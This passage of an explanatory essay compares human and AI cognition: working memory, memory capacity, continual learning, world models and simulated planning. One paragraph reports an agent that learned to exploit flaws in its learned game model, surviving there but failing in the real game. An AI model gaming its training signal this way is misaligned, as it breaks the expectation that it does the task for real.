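The simple model also assumes that every mistake ruins the task, but an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes that would otherwise have ruined the task, its horizon becomes ten times as long, even though it makes mistakes just as often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the METR paper that introduced time horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. People depend on correction too. Nobody works for seven years without a lapse, but a mathematician who writes a false line can find it later.

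AI models may be much less reliable in ordinary work than in METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from test results with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, compared with the 26.7 hours extrapolated for the best models in September. Real work includes vague requests and problems that nobody could solve, and a model will fail at some of these however well it concentrates. Even so, the gap is a strong reason not to treat METR's figures as a measure of how long a model can work unsupervised in an office.

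### Paper as extra working memory

Bostrom thinks machines could clearly have better working memories than people. Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, questioned how much that would help. If working memory is a place to keep information handy, she argued, people can already use paper for that. If it is more like juggling, with several ideas active at once, she saw no special reason to expect machines to be much better at it.

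The first half of this objection is good. Hardly anyone can multiply two four-digit numbers in their head, but most people can do it with a pencil. Words can also help. Xie and Alanwar describe research on the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words. The Pirahã can match even large sets of objects one to one, but they make mistakes when they have to remember the quantity. Human culture has long extended working memory, so the fair comparison is between a machine and a person with notes.

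People read their notes back at only a few words a second, and they can combine only a few items at a time. A lawyer reading page 700 of a contract will notice a conflict with page 12 only if page 12 comes to mind. When both pages are in a language model's context, its attention compares them directly, though the model may still miss the conflict.

Juggling is harder because the work can rise steeply with the number of ideas. If a mind has to compare every pair of ideas it is holding, going from four ideas to nine raises the number of comparisons from 6 to 36. If it has to try them in every possible order, the number of orders rises from 24 to 362,880. This growth might be why human working memory is so small, and it would affect a machine too. A model's attention mechanism avoids the steepest growth by comparing tokens only in pairs, which is how hardware can handle a million of them. To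 combine three or more ideas, the model has to use several layers or write out the steps. Machines have therefore gone well beyond what paper can do, but nobody knows whether they can juggle a million items in the full sense Grace meant.

### The uses of a narrow channel

Neil Lawrence argues that a narrow communication channel forces people to form compact abstractions, which suggests that the small size of human working memory may be an advantage. In *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*, the mathematician David Ruelle (2022) argues that because people are slow and can hold only about seven things in mind, they prefer short statements and give names to concepts. For example, mathematicians talk about groups and compact spaces, although these structures are generally not visible in the axioms from which mathematics starts.

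Xie and Alanwar report on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that computers can check, in which definitions refer to earlier ones by name. A definition's full length, with every name spelled out, grows exponentially with the levels of nesting, but its written form stays about the same length. A mind that could easily hold the full version would have less reason to invent the names.

But machines have other reasons to compress. To predict text well, a language model has to find patterns that hold across many examples, and these patterns can be useful far beyond text. Xie and Alanwar cite a test in which a model that had learned mainly from text compressed small pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. They also report that language models compress concepts more than people do, recovering the boundaries of human categories but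 losing fine distinctions that people keep. If anything, these models abstract too much, the opposite of what we would expect from Lawrence's argument.

Lawrence's argument is stronger against a machine that could not borrow concepts from human writing and had to form its own. If forming concepts turned out to require a narrow channel, designers could build one into part of the machine and leave the rest wide.

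Because readers can take in only so much, a research paper condenses months of false starts into a short account, losing detail. Xie and Alanwar describe an alternative for AI agents, a package that keeps the raw evidence and a record of the paths the researchers tried. In tests on two sets of research tasks, accuracy on questions about the work rose from 72.4% with ordinary papers to 93.7% with the packages.

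## Memory: how much is kept and whether it can be used

A context window empties when the task ends, however much it held. Long-term memory determines what a mind still knows a month later. Machines don't clearly have the advantage here, even though a cheap phone can store more text than anyone could learn in a lifetime. Estimates of how much people can remember differ by a factor of half a million, and today's language models learn almost nothing lasting once their training is over.

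### How much a person remembers

In the 1980s, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the size of human memory from people's performance on tests. He collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or heard short pieces of music, and then tried to recall or recognize them minutes or days later. Many also tested people who had never seen the material, which showed how much people could guess. From the difference, Landauer calculated how many bits people had retained and divided this by the time they spent studying. The result was about one or two bits a second, whatever the material.

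Someone who is awake 16 hours a day for 70 years has about 1.5 billion seconds in which to learn. At Landauer's rate, and allowing for forgetting, they would retain roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Good's guess that a person can learn at most ten million statements agrees with this if each statement takes about 100 bits. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom cites an estimate of a billion bits and adds that even a basic smartphone stores about a hundred times as much.

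An estimate based on anatomy is far larger. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, describes an upper bound of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or just over 60 terabytes (Cook rounds it to 50). This comes from multiplying the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each, enough to distinguish 32 strengths of connection. It is an upper bound because it assumes that every synapse stores something different and does nothing else. Synapses are also needed to process sights and move muscles, and a brain that kept each memory in only one place would lose it if the cell there died.

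Cook also considers someone who takes in 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping. That person would take in less than 4 gigabytes, or about 32 billion bits, which would fill less than a ten-thousandth of the synaptic capacity. If the bound is even roughly right, human memory is limited by how slowly people take in information and how much of it they fail to keep or find again, rather than by lack of room.

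Cook, however, doubts that synapses hold lasting memories. In the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming memories, most of the tiny spines that carry synapses last only about two weeks, but memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that the machinery that reads genes in the cell nucleus stores memories instead. Most neuroscientists still favor synapses. If Cook is right, the synaptic figure is not an upper bound on memory, because it omits storage in the nucleus.

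### How much a model remembers

Researchers can measure a model's memory more directly, because they control everything it learns. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens. A model can often predict ordinary text it has never seen, but it can predict a random sequence well only if it has memorized it. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. The researchers calculated how many bits someone with access to the model would still need to record the sequences, and counted the reduction from the original total as the model's memory.

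The models memorized small sets of sequences completely. With larger sets, the total amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits added little capacity, raising the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. Training does not always find the best settings, so the true capacity may be somewhat higher.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appears a thousand times in training. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Shrinking each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but shrinking it to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

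Some models have a trillion parameters. The table compares such a model with the human estimates.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| What a person retains, by Landauer's estimate | 1 billion |
| What a person could take in over 100 years at 10 bits a second | 32 billion |
| Capacity of a trillion parameters at 2 bits each | 2 trillion |
| Capacity of a trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each | 3.6 trillion |
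| Raw size of a trillion parameters at 16 bits each | 16 trillion |
| Upper bound from human synapses | 500 trillion |

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model holds 3,600 times as much information as Landauer estimated a person does, but less than a hundredth of the synaptic bound. Landauer's estimate is the better comparison because he and Morris and colleagues both measured how much information could be retrieved from a memory. The synaptic bound counts every state the hardware could be in, whether or not the brain uses it, so it should be compared with the raw size of the parameters, which is about 3% of the bound. The brain may well have the larger capacity, even though far more information can be retrieved from the model.

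This conclusion has two weak points. Landauer's tests leave out skills such as riding a bicycle, which may take up a lot of memory. The models that Morris and colleagues filled with random sequences had at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a model with a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. Even if the comparison were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the model would still store more than a person.

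A model nevertheless cannot keep most of the text it is trained on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about 0.002 bits per token, so it must lose nearly all of the exact wording. The text it can repeat word for word is mostly text that occurs many times in the training data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that models repeat more of their training text when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the training data and when the prompt quotes more of it. Human memory for exact words is similar in that people can recite songs they have heard dozens of times, especially if someone sings them the first line.

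### Parameters, context and files

An AI system can keep information in its parameters, in its context window or in external files. Information usually enters the parameters through training, which spreads each fact across many parameters that also hold other facts, rather than giving it its own address as a hard disk would. The model then uses its parameters to calculate an answer from the words of a question, without having to search for the fact. This is fast, and it lets the model combine things it learned from different texts.

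But the calculation produces an answer even when the model knows nothing about the subject. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. Napoleon never fought in South Africa, but a model may describe the strategy anyway. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned 4 of the 10 points for retrieval by fluently producing ideas and words from memory, but none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

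The context window keeps the exact words of a text, and the model uses attention to find the relevant parts, though less reliably as the text gets longer. A model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its context. But according to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, what it learns this way disappears before the next conversation.

External files last and have almost no size limit. Two or three of the largest hard drives could hold as much as the synaptic bound for a human brain. But a model cannot attend to a file directly, so other software has to bring the right passage into the context window. In one common method, retrieval-augmented generation, the software divides documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then does the same with the user's question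 and adds the passages whose lists are closest to the context window. An agent can also search files by keyword and write notes for later use.

The search is the weak point. Suppose an agent notes in March that a client's office has a disused elevator shaft, and in June it has to plan the office's ventilation. The shaft might be the best place for the ducts. But a note about elevators has little in common with a question about ventilation, so the search may well miss it, with no sign to the agent that it has done so. Someone who had walked around the building would probably think of the shaft. Good's remark that the "near magic" of human memory lies in finding the right item at the right moment still applies.

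Researchers disagree about whether files should count as part of a machine's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues think long contexts and search tools only make up for the lack of real long-term memory. Long contexts take a lot of computing power and do not work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would rather test a system together with its built-in tools, though they admit this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. If the question is what a machine can achieve, the files should count. But then people's notes and libraries should count too, just as paper does for working memory, and the machine's advantage is mostly that it reads much faster.

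### Learning after training

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, following a theory that psychologists developed from a century of human test results. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

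Most people would find the tests of storing new memories easy. A system might have to summarize the ending of a story the user showed it the day before, repeat a grocery list from earlier in the day, or format a balance sheet by a rule mentioned that week. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with a total score of 90% but no ability to store memories would still have a kind of amnesia.

Their results date from October 2025, and products have changed since. PaperAgent, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs*, reports that OpenAI released a new memory system for ChatGPT in June 2026, and that its success at recalling past information rose from 41.5% to 82.8%. Such a system would presumably score above zero if the test allowed built-in tools. But a model's parameters rarely change after release. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described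 deployed models as "largely static", with knowledge that stops at a fixed date.

A language model has what it learned in training and what is in its context window, but no natural way to add the second to the first. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this condition to anterograde amnesia. The best-known patient with anterograde amnesia was Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus in an operation in 1953. He remembered his childhood and could hold a conversation, but he soon forgot that it had taken place.

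Developers could go on training the model, but new learning tends to damage old skills. Most researchers call this problem "catastrophic forgetting" (Behrouz and Mirrokni, *Introducing Nested Learning*, 2025). It happens because different skills depend on the same parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, both set to 2. An old skill works as long as they add up to 4, and a new skill requires the first to be 5. Training on the new skill raises the first parameter to 5 and leaves the second at 2, so the sum becomes 7 and the old skill is lost. Values of 5 and −1 would support both skills, but nothing in the new examples pushes the second parameter toward −1.

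Training on old and new examples together largely avoids this, but it costs far too much to repeat whenever a model meets something new. Researchers are therefore looking for cheaper methods. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight of them on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. One of its measures is backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks by the time the model has learned the last one:

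BWT = [(*R*(*K*, 1) − *R*(1, 1)) + … + (*R*(*K*, *K* − 1) − *R*(*K* − 1, *K* − 1))] / (*K* − 1)

Here *K* is the number of tasks, and *R*(*i*, *j*) is the accuracy on task *j* after the model has learned task *i*. Suppose a model learns three tasks. By the end, its accuracy on the first has fallen from 80% to 60%, and its accuracy on the second from 70% to 66%. The backward transfer is then (−20 − 4)/2, or −12 percentage points.

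In one experiment, a model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, and then to answer biology questions. A method that only rewrites the model's instructions raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all the gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. Another method, self-distillation, trains each new version of the model to give answers close to the previous version's. It was the only method to finish at or above the starting level on all three tasks.

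The same caution is a handicap when facts change. Another experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Self-distillation made it hard for the model to replace the outdated facts, a failure that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, was best at updating facts but did badly when the rewards were unreliable.

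Brains face the same problem but largely avoid it, partly by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus records the day's events quickly. During sleep it replays them to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which changes slowly and so preserves what it already holds. In experiments by Maxim Bazhenov and colleagues, a sleep-like phase of replay restored skills that an artificial network had overwritten (UC San Diego, 2022). Brains may have other defenses. In a computer model described in The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026), memories could share neurons without erasing one another because inhibitory signals acted on particular branches of a neuron rather than the whole cell.

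Sleep became a popular idea in AI research in 2026. Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep* notes that *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* appeared about a week before Behrouz and colleagues published their own paper on sleep. In their version, sleep has two stages. During consolidation, the model activates spare parameters and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have learned. During "dreaming", it writes its own practice material about the new knowledge, and training rewards it for material that improves its performance.

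Behrouz and colleagues tested this by asking a model about passages it had studied but could no longer see. Before studying, it answered 31.9% of the questions correctly. Ordinary training on 200 passages raised this to only 32.0%. SEAL, an earlier method from MIT that also has the model write its own study material, reached 43.2%. The sleep method did best, at 46.2%, which is still less than half. Without dreaming, its score was only 36.2%, so a model seems to learn much more from restating a text in its own words than from just reading it.

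A model can also change its parameters without training. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports an experiment by Jiajun Fan's team in which a model with 27 billion parameters examined its failures on math problems and edited its own parameters. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. The model had often run out of space before finishing an answer, and the edit corrected this, so the result is better evidence that models can fix their faults than that they can store new knowledge.

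None of these difficulties looks like a barrier for machines in general. Brains also store many memories in shared connections, yet they keep learning for decades, so the problem has at least one solution. Machines have an extra option, since their designers can add parameters when the old ones are full. For now, people have an advantage. After two years in a job, a person has absorbed thousands of small lessons about the customers, colleagues and equipment. A model that had done the same job for two years would have a large pile of notes and its original parameters, unless its developer had replaced it with a newer model.

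### Whether perfect recall would help

If researchers solve continual learning, a machine could remember everything that happened to it. Some evidence suggests that this would make it think worse. The psychologist Alexander Luria spent about thirty years studying Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian newspaper reporter who could repeat long lists of words and numbers years after learning them. Shereshevsky once memorized a table of numbers without noticing that its rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6. He found faces hard to recognize because their expressions kept changing, and he struggled to grasp the gist of a story because every word called up a vivid image.

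A single case cannot show that a good memory harms thought. Shereshevsky may instead have been distracted by his strong synesthesia, a condition in which sounds and words set off colors, tastes and images. His memory was not perfect either. He remembered words by picturing objects along a familiar street, and he once left out the word "egg" because he had pictured the egg against a white wall.

There may be no one with perfect recall. Zheng and Meister consider the evidence for photographic memory weak, because anyone with such a memory should win every memory contest. They also discuss an artist who paints detailed cityscapes after a helicopter flight. Even if he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have needed to take in only about 4 bits a second during a 45-minute flight.

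The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland made a better argument in 2017. They think the purpose of memory is to help people make good decisions, and that forgetting helps in two ways. It clears out outdated information, such as where you parked yesterday. It also prevents overfitting, which means treating incidental details of past cases as rules. A child bitten by a brown dog on a Tuesday should learn to be careful around strange dogs, whatever their color or the day of the week.

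Both points apply to language models. Some methods have trouble with changed facts because they fail to forget the old ones. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to generalize. This may be because a model that can't store every example separately has to find what the examples have in common. If so, a machine with a much larger memory might need much more data before it learned anything general.

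But a mind does not have to forget in order to generalize. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network large enough to fit every training example exactly can still do well on new ones. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that memorizing can even be necessary, because some kinds of cases are so rare that a learner sees only one example. For example, a doctor who has seen a rare disease once should remember that patient.

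A machine could also keep general patterns in its parameters and a complete record in its files. If a fact changed, the system could use the newer entry and still look up the old one when asked what was true in 2025. People do something similar with diaries, but few diaries are complete and nobody can reread a whole one in seconds. The files would get harder to search as they grew, because more old notes would resemble any new question. The machine would therefore need a substitute for forgetting, such as a rule that ranks a note lower the longer it goes unused.

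## Imagination as simulation: trying out events before they happen

Memory also supplies much of the material for imagining events that have not happened. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories after his operation, also had severe trouble thinking about the future, according to the review *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*.

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus and ten similar people without such damage to imagine ten scenes, such as a beach, a museum or a possible event the next weekend, and describe them in as much detail as they could. The researchers scored the richness of the scenes from 0 to 60, and the patients averaged 27.5, compared with 45.1 for the others. The patients' scenes also lacked a coherent layout and were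 more like separate images than a single place.

*Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* sets out two main explanations. The first is that people imagine the future by recombining details of past experiences, so someone who cannot retrieve those details has few to recombine. The second is that the hippocampus assembles details into a coherent scene, whether remembered or invented. Hassabis and colleagues gave one patient pictures, sounds and smells, and the scenes he imagined did not improve. This favors the second explanation, but only weakly, because it comes from one person.

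Another of the five patients imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) compared him with a similar patient, Jon. Both had lost half the volume of their hippocampi, but the remaining tissue was active in brain scans and may have been enough. Some kinds of simulation may not need the hippocampus much. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014), patients did about as well as other people at working out how a sequence of events could have gone differently, in tasks that did not draw on their own past. A machine may likewise be able to reason about alternatives without picturing them.

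### One ball at a time

Healthy people's imaginations are also more limited than they feel. In a test described in Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches*, people pictured someone walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table, then answered questions about details such as the ball's color and the table's shape. *Non-commitment in mental imagery* (Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman, 2023) reported five studies with more than 1,800 people, in which most had left basic features like these undecided. This was true even of people who said they had pictured the scene very vividly.

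Moving things in the imagination is harder still. For *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman showed people animations of bouncing balls that vanished in midair and asked them when the balls would have landed. People were good at this with one ball, but with two, their answers best fitted a model that moves only one ball at a time. Ullman told the Harvard Gazette, in *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), that offering "a bunch of money" for correct answers made no difference.

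People also simulate only a few futures and do not look far into them. For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described 121 board games to people who had never played most of them. In one experiment, 238 people judged who was likely to win. The researchers tried to reproduce these judgments with computer models that played against themselves. The best model looked one move ahead and played each game about six times. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's judgments, almost as much as the noise in the data allowed. A model that looked about five moves ahead accounted for only 65%.

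Shallow simulation can still work well. People's judgments tracked the results of perfect play fairly closely, and the shallow model ran about 700 times faster than the deeper one. People also save effort by ignoring most of what they could do. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, conclude that people by default consider actions that are likely and generally valuable. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* describes how people similarly reuse or recombine possibilities they have considered before. But a person with these habits may never consider an unusual action that would have worked better.

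### Searching through possible moves

A machine can simulate the future exactly if it has the complete rules and the complete starting state. A chess program can apply a legal move to the current position and get the next position without error. It can repeat this for any number of moves, compare the positions it reaches and choose the move that leads to the best one. The same approach works for many tasks on a computer. An agent can copy a software system, try a command on the copy and check the result before running it on the original.

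The difficulty is the number of possible futures. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so the next two moves by each player can go about 1.5 million ways (35 × 35 × 35 × 35). If a program tries every move, running it a million times faster therefore lets it look ahead only about two more moves by each player. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so no computer could go through them all.

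Chess programs do better with alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect their choice. At best, it reduces the 35 moves available at each turn to the equivalent of about six, so a million-fold speed-up lets the program look nearly eight turns further ahead. Judging which moves are worth considering can help much more, but the program might discard the winning move. If it could pick the three moves worth considering at each turn, a million positions would take it more than twelve turns ahead, compared with four if it had to consider all 35.

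AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned this kind of judgment. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it starts with the rules and a neural network. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, AlphaZero runs many simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then adds that value to the running average of every move along the line. At each turn in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest score on a formula that, in simplified form, is

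*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is the number of simulations in which the program has tried it, and *N* is the total for all moves from that position. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and there are two moves. The first has an average result of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 and 89 simulations, so its score is about 0.57. The second has an average result of 0.4, a probability of 0.3 and 11 simulations, so its score is 0.65. The program tries the second move next because it has explored that move so little. When the simulations end, the program plays a move it tried often, usually the one it tried most.

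AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the choices the search had made, and its estimates of the outcome came closer to the actual result. The network's predictions in the next game therefore reflected what the program had found by searching in the last one.

In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so knowing which positions to examine mattered more than speed during play. But AlphaZero needed speed to learn this. It overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training because 5,000 specialized chips were generating practice games.

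People are also selective about where they search. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues analyzed more than 12 million games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025). Players thought longer in positions where a deeper search would improve their move, and stronger players did this more consistently. A chess program has an advantage because it can combine good judgment with thousands of accurate simulations, while a person has to keep each imagined position in a small working memory.

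### Learning how the world works

Nobody can write down complete rules for what happens in a kitchen or on a street, so a machine that plans there has to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen after a given action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943, before AI was a field, that living things carry working models of the world in their minds.

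DeepMind's MuZero showed that a learned model could match an exact one in some games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it plans without being given the rules. One part of MuZero turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second part takes the hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third estimates which actions are promising and how well things will go in the long run. MuZero searches through these predicted states much as AlphaZero searches through real positions, then acts and searches again from what it observes.

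MuZero's training only requires the hidden state to contain whatever helps predict rewards, good actions and results. The state does not have to resemble the board. This saves a lot of work, since most details of a scene do not matter to a decision. People who imagine a falling ball without giving it a color may be saving effort in the same way. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

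A machine can also use a world model for practice, as the Dreamer systems of Danijar Hafner and colleagues do. The world model learns from recorded experience and then generates imagined sequences of events. The system uses these sequences to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which it can apply in the real environment without simulating anything first. In 2023, DreamerV3 became the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without learning from human play. In 2025, Dreamer 4 collected diamonds after learning only from recordings of people playing, without practicing in the game itself. The task can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

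Other recent models learn from video. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To move an object, the model is given a camera image of the current scene and an image of the goal. It predicts the results of many sequences of movements, in an abstract form rather than as pictures, and selects the sequence whose result is closest to the goal. The robot makes the first movement, and the model plans again from a new image. In laboratories that were not in its training data, robots using the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

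Language models can simulate events in words. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), a language model learns to predict how an environment will change after an action, and an agent uses the imagined steps to choose its actions. The training data include the agent's own attempts as well as expert demonstrations. Experts rarely make bad moves, so a model trained only on their behavior would learn little about what follows a mistake.

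An agent that has a simulator may not use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents given one did not benefit as they should have. Training may help. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a single model that generates images of possible futures and reasons about them. Through trial and error, Agima learned to compare several futures mainly at critical decisions. It could also plan several steps without seeing the real results in between, and it worked in settings that differed from its training. The tests covered only four environments, so they don't show how well such an agent would plan in ordinary life.

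### When errors feed on themselves

A learned model makes small mistakes, and in a long simulation each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a standard limit on how large the total error can become. If the model is wrong by at most *ε* at each step, then after *K* steps the error is at most

*ε*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*K*−1))

where *L* is the most by which one step of the model can multiply a difference between two starting states. Suppose a model predicts the position of an object to within a millimeter at each step.

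| *L* | Largest error after 10 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 mm | 5 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.2 | 26 mm | 45 m |

When *L* is below 1, old errors shrink and the total stays small. When *L* is above 1, even a very accurate model can soon become useless, though actual errors may be well below the limit. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small differences grow whatever model the forecaster uses.

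*SmallWorlds* (2025) measured this growth in simple simulated environments. A model called MoSim was fairly accurate over short periods, but its errors grew exponentially over longer ones. Three other models were more stable. In a test with a spinning object, errors eventually fell, probably because the object stopped moving and became easy to predict.

Designers can limit these errors in several ways. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many systems simulate only a few steps or estimate how uncertain their predictions are, for example by comparing several models. A system can also predict a whole sequence at once, so that no prediction builds on the last. In experiments reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model of this kind accumulated less error than models that predicted one step at a time. People can also limit errors by checking what has actually happened.

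Comparing more plans can make a model's errors more harmful, because a planner picks the plan that looks best, and a plan may look best only because the model overrates it. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. On average, the chosen plan will look 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With a million plans, the figure rises to 4.9. A faster machine can therefore be misled more than a slower one with the same flawed model.

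In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent discovered movements that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing. In one version, it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random to prevent such tricks. The agent's average survival time fell to 918 steps in the model but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

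MuZero's results suggest that simulation helps more when the model is accurate. In Go, MuZero played about as well as a program that had the exact rules, even when both searched for 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, extra simulations helped much less, and not at all beyond about 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate there.

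*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic videos of possible futures and still be unreliable for planning, because it may lose track of hidden objects or get causes wrong. Human imagination can mislead in the same way, since a vivid daydream can leave out the thing that would make a plan fail.

### From simulation to real robots

Robots are a hard test of simulated experience because real motors, surfaces and cameras never behave exactly as a simulator predicts. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robotic hand in simulation to turn a block to requested positions. When the simulator always used the same physical settings, the real hand usually failed at the first attempt. OpenAI then randomly varied the friction, weights, colors and other properties during training, so the control program had to work under many slightly different conditions.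 After this training, the real hand typically managed 13 turns in a row.

The following year, OpenAI used a similar method to teach a robotic hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which turns to make, and the learned program moved the fingers. The hand completed 60% of attempts that needed 15 turns of the cube's faces, but only 20% of those that needed 26. It had practiced for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

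Simulated practice has also produced a robot that can beat human champions. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift, an autonomous racing drone, in a simulator that they corrected with measurements from real flights. In 2023, they reported that it won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and set the fastest time. Recent work tries to improve the simulators. *SkyJEPA* (2026) describes a learned model for drones that links its abstract predictions to physical quantities to keep long simulations stable.

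Swift's weaknesses came partly from what its training had left out. Human pilots could often carry on after a crash if their drone still worked, but Swift could not, because nobody had trained it to recover from one. Pilots also coped better with changes in lighting.

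## Imagination as invention: producing new ideas

A simulation can test a plan, but something has to come up with the plan first. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, author of *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished three ways of producing new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people don't usually put together, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted style of thought. A composer can follow the rules of the fugue, for example, and still write one unlike any heard before. Transformational creativity changes a rule of the style, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a point off a given line is parallel to that line. Nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped this rule and discovered geometries with many such parallels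 or none.

Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to the world. The difference matters for language models, because a suggestion that surprises a user may come straight from a paper in the training data.

Creativity is hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues note that researchers often require a creative product to be both novel and good, but that judgments of quality are subjective and differ between fields, especially when a product has entirely new features. They suggest instead measuring abilities that contribute to creativity, such as producing many distinct ideas.

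### Proposing, testing and keeping the best

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that people invent by trial and error, producing variations without knowing which will succeed and keeping the ones that do. Computers can do the same on a huge scale, using a method called generate-and-test.

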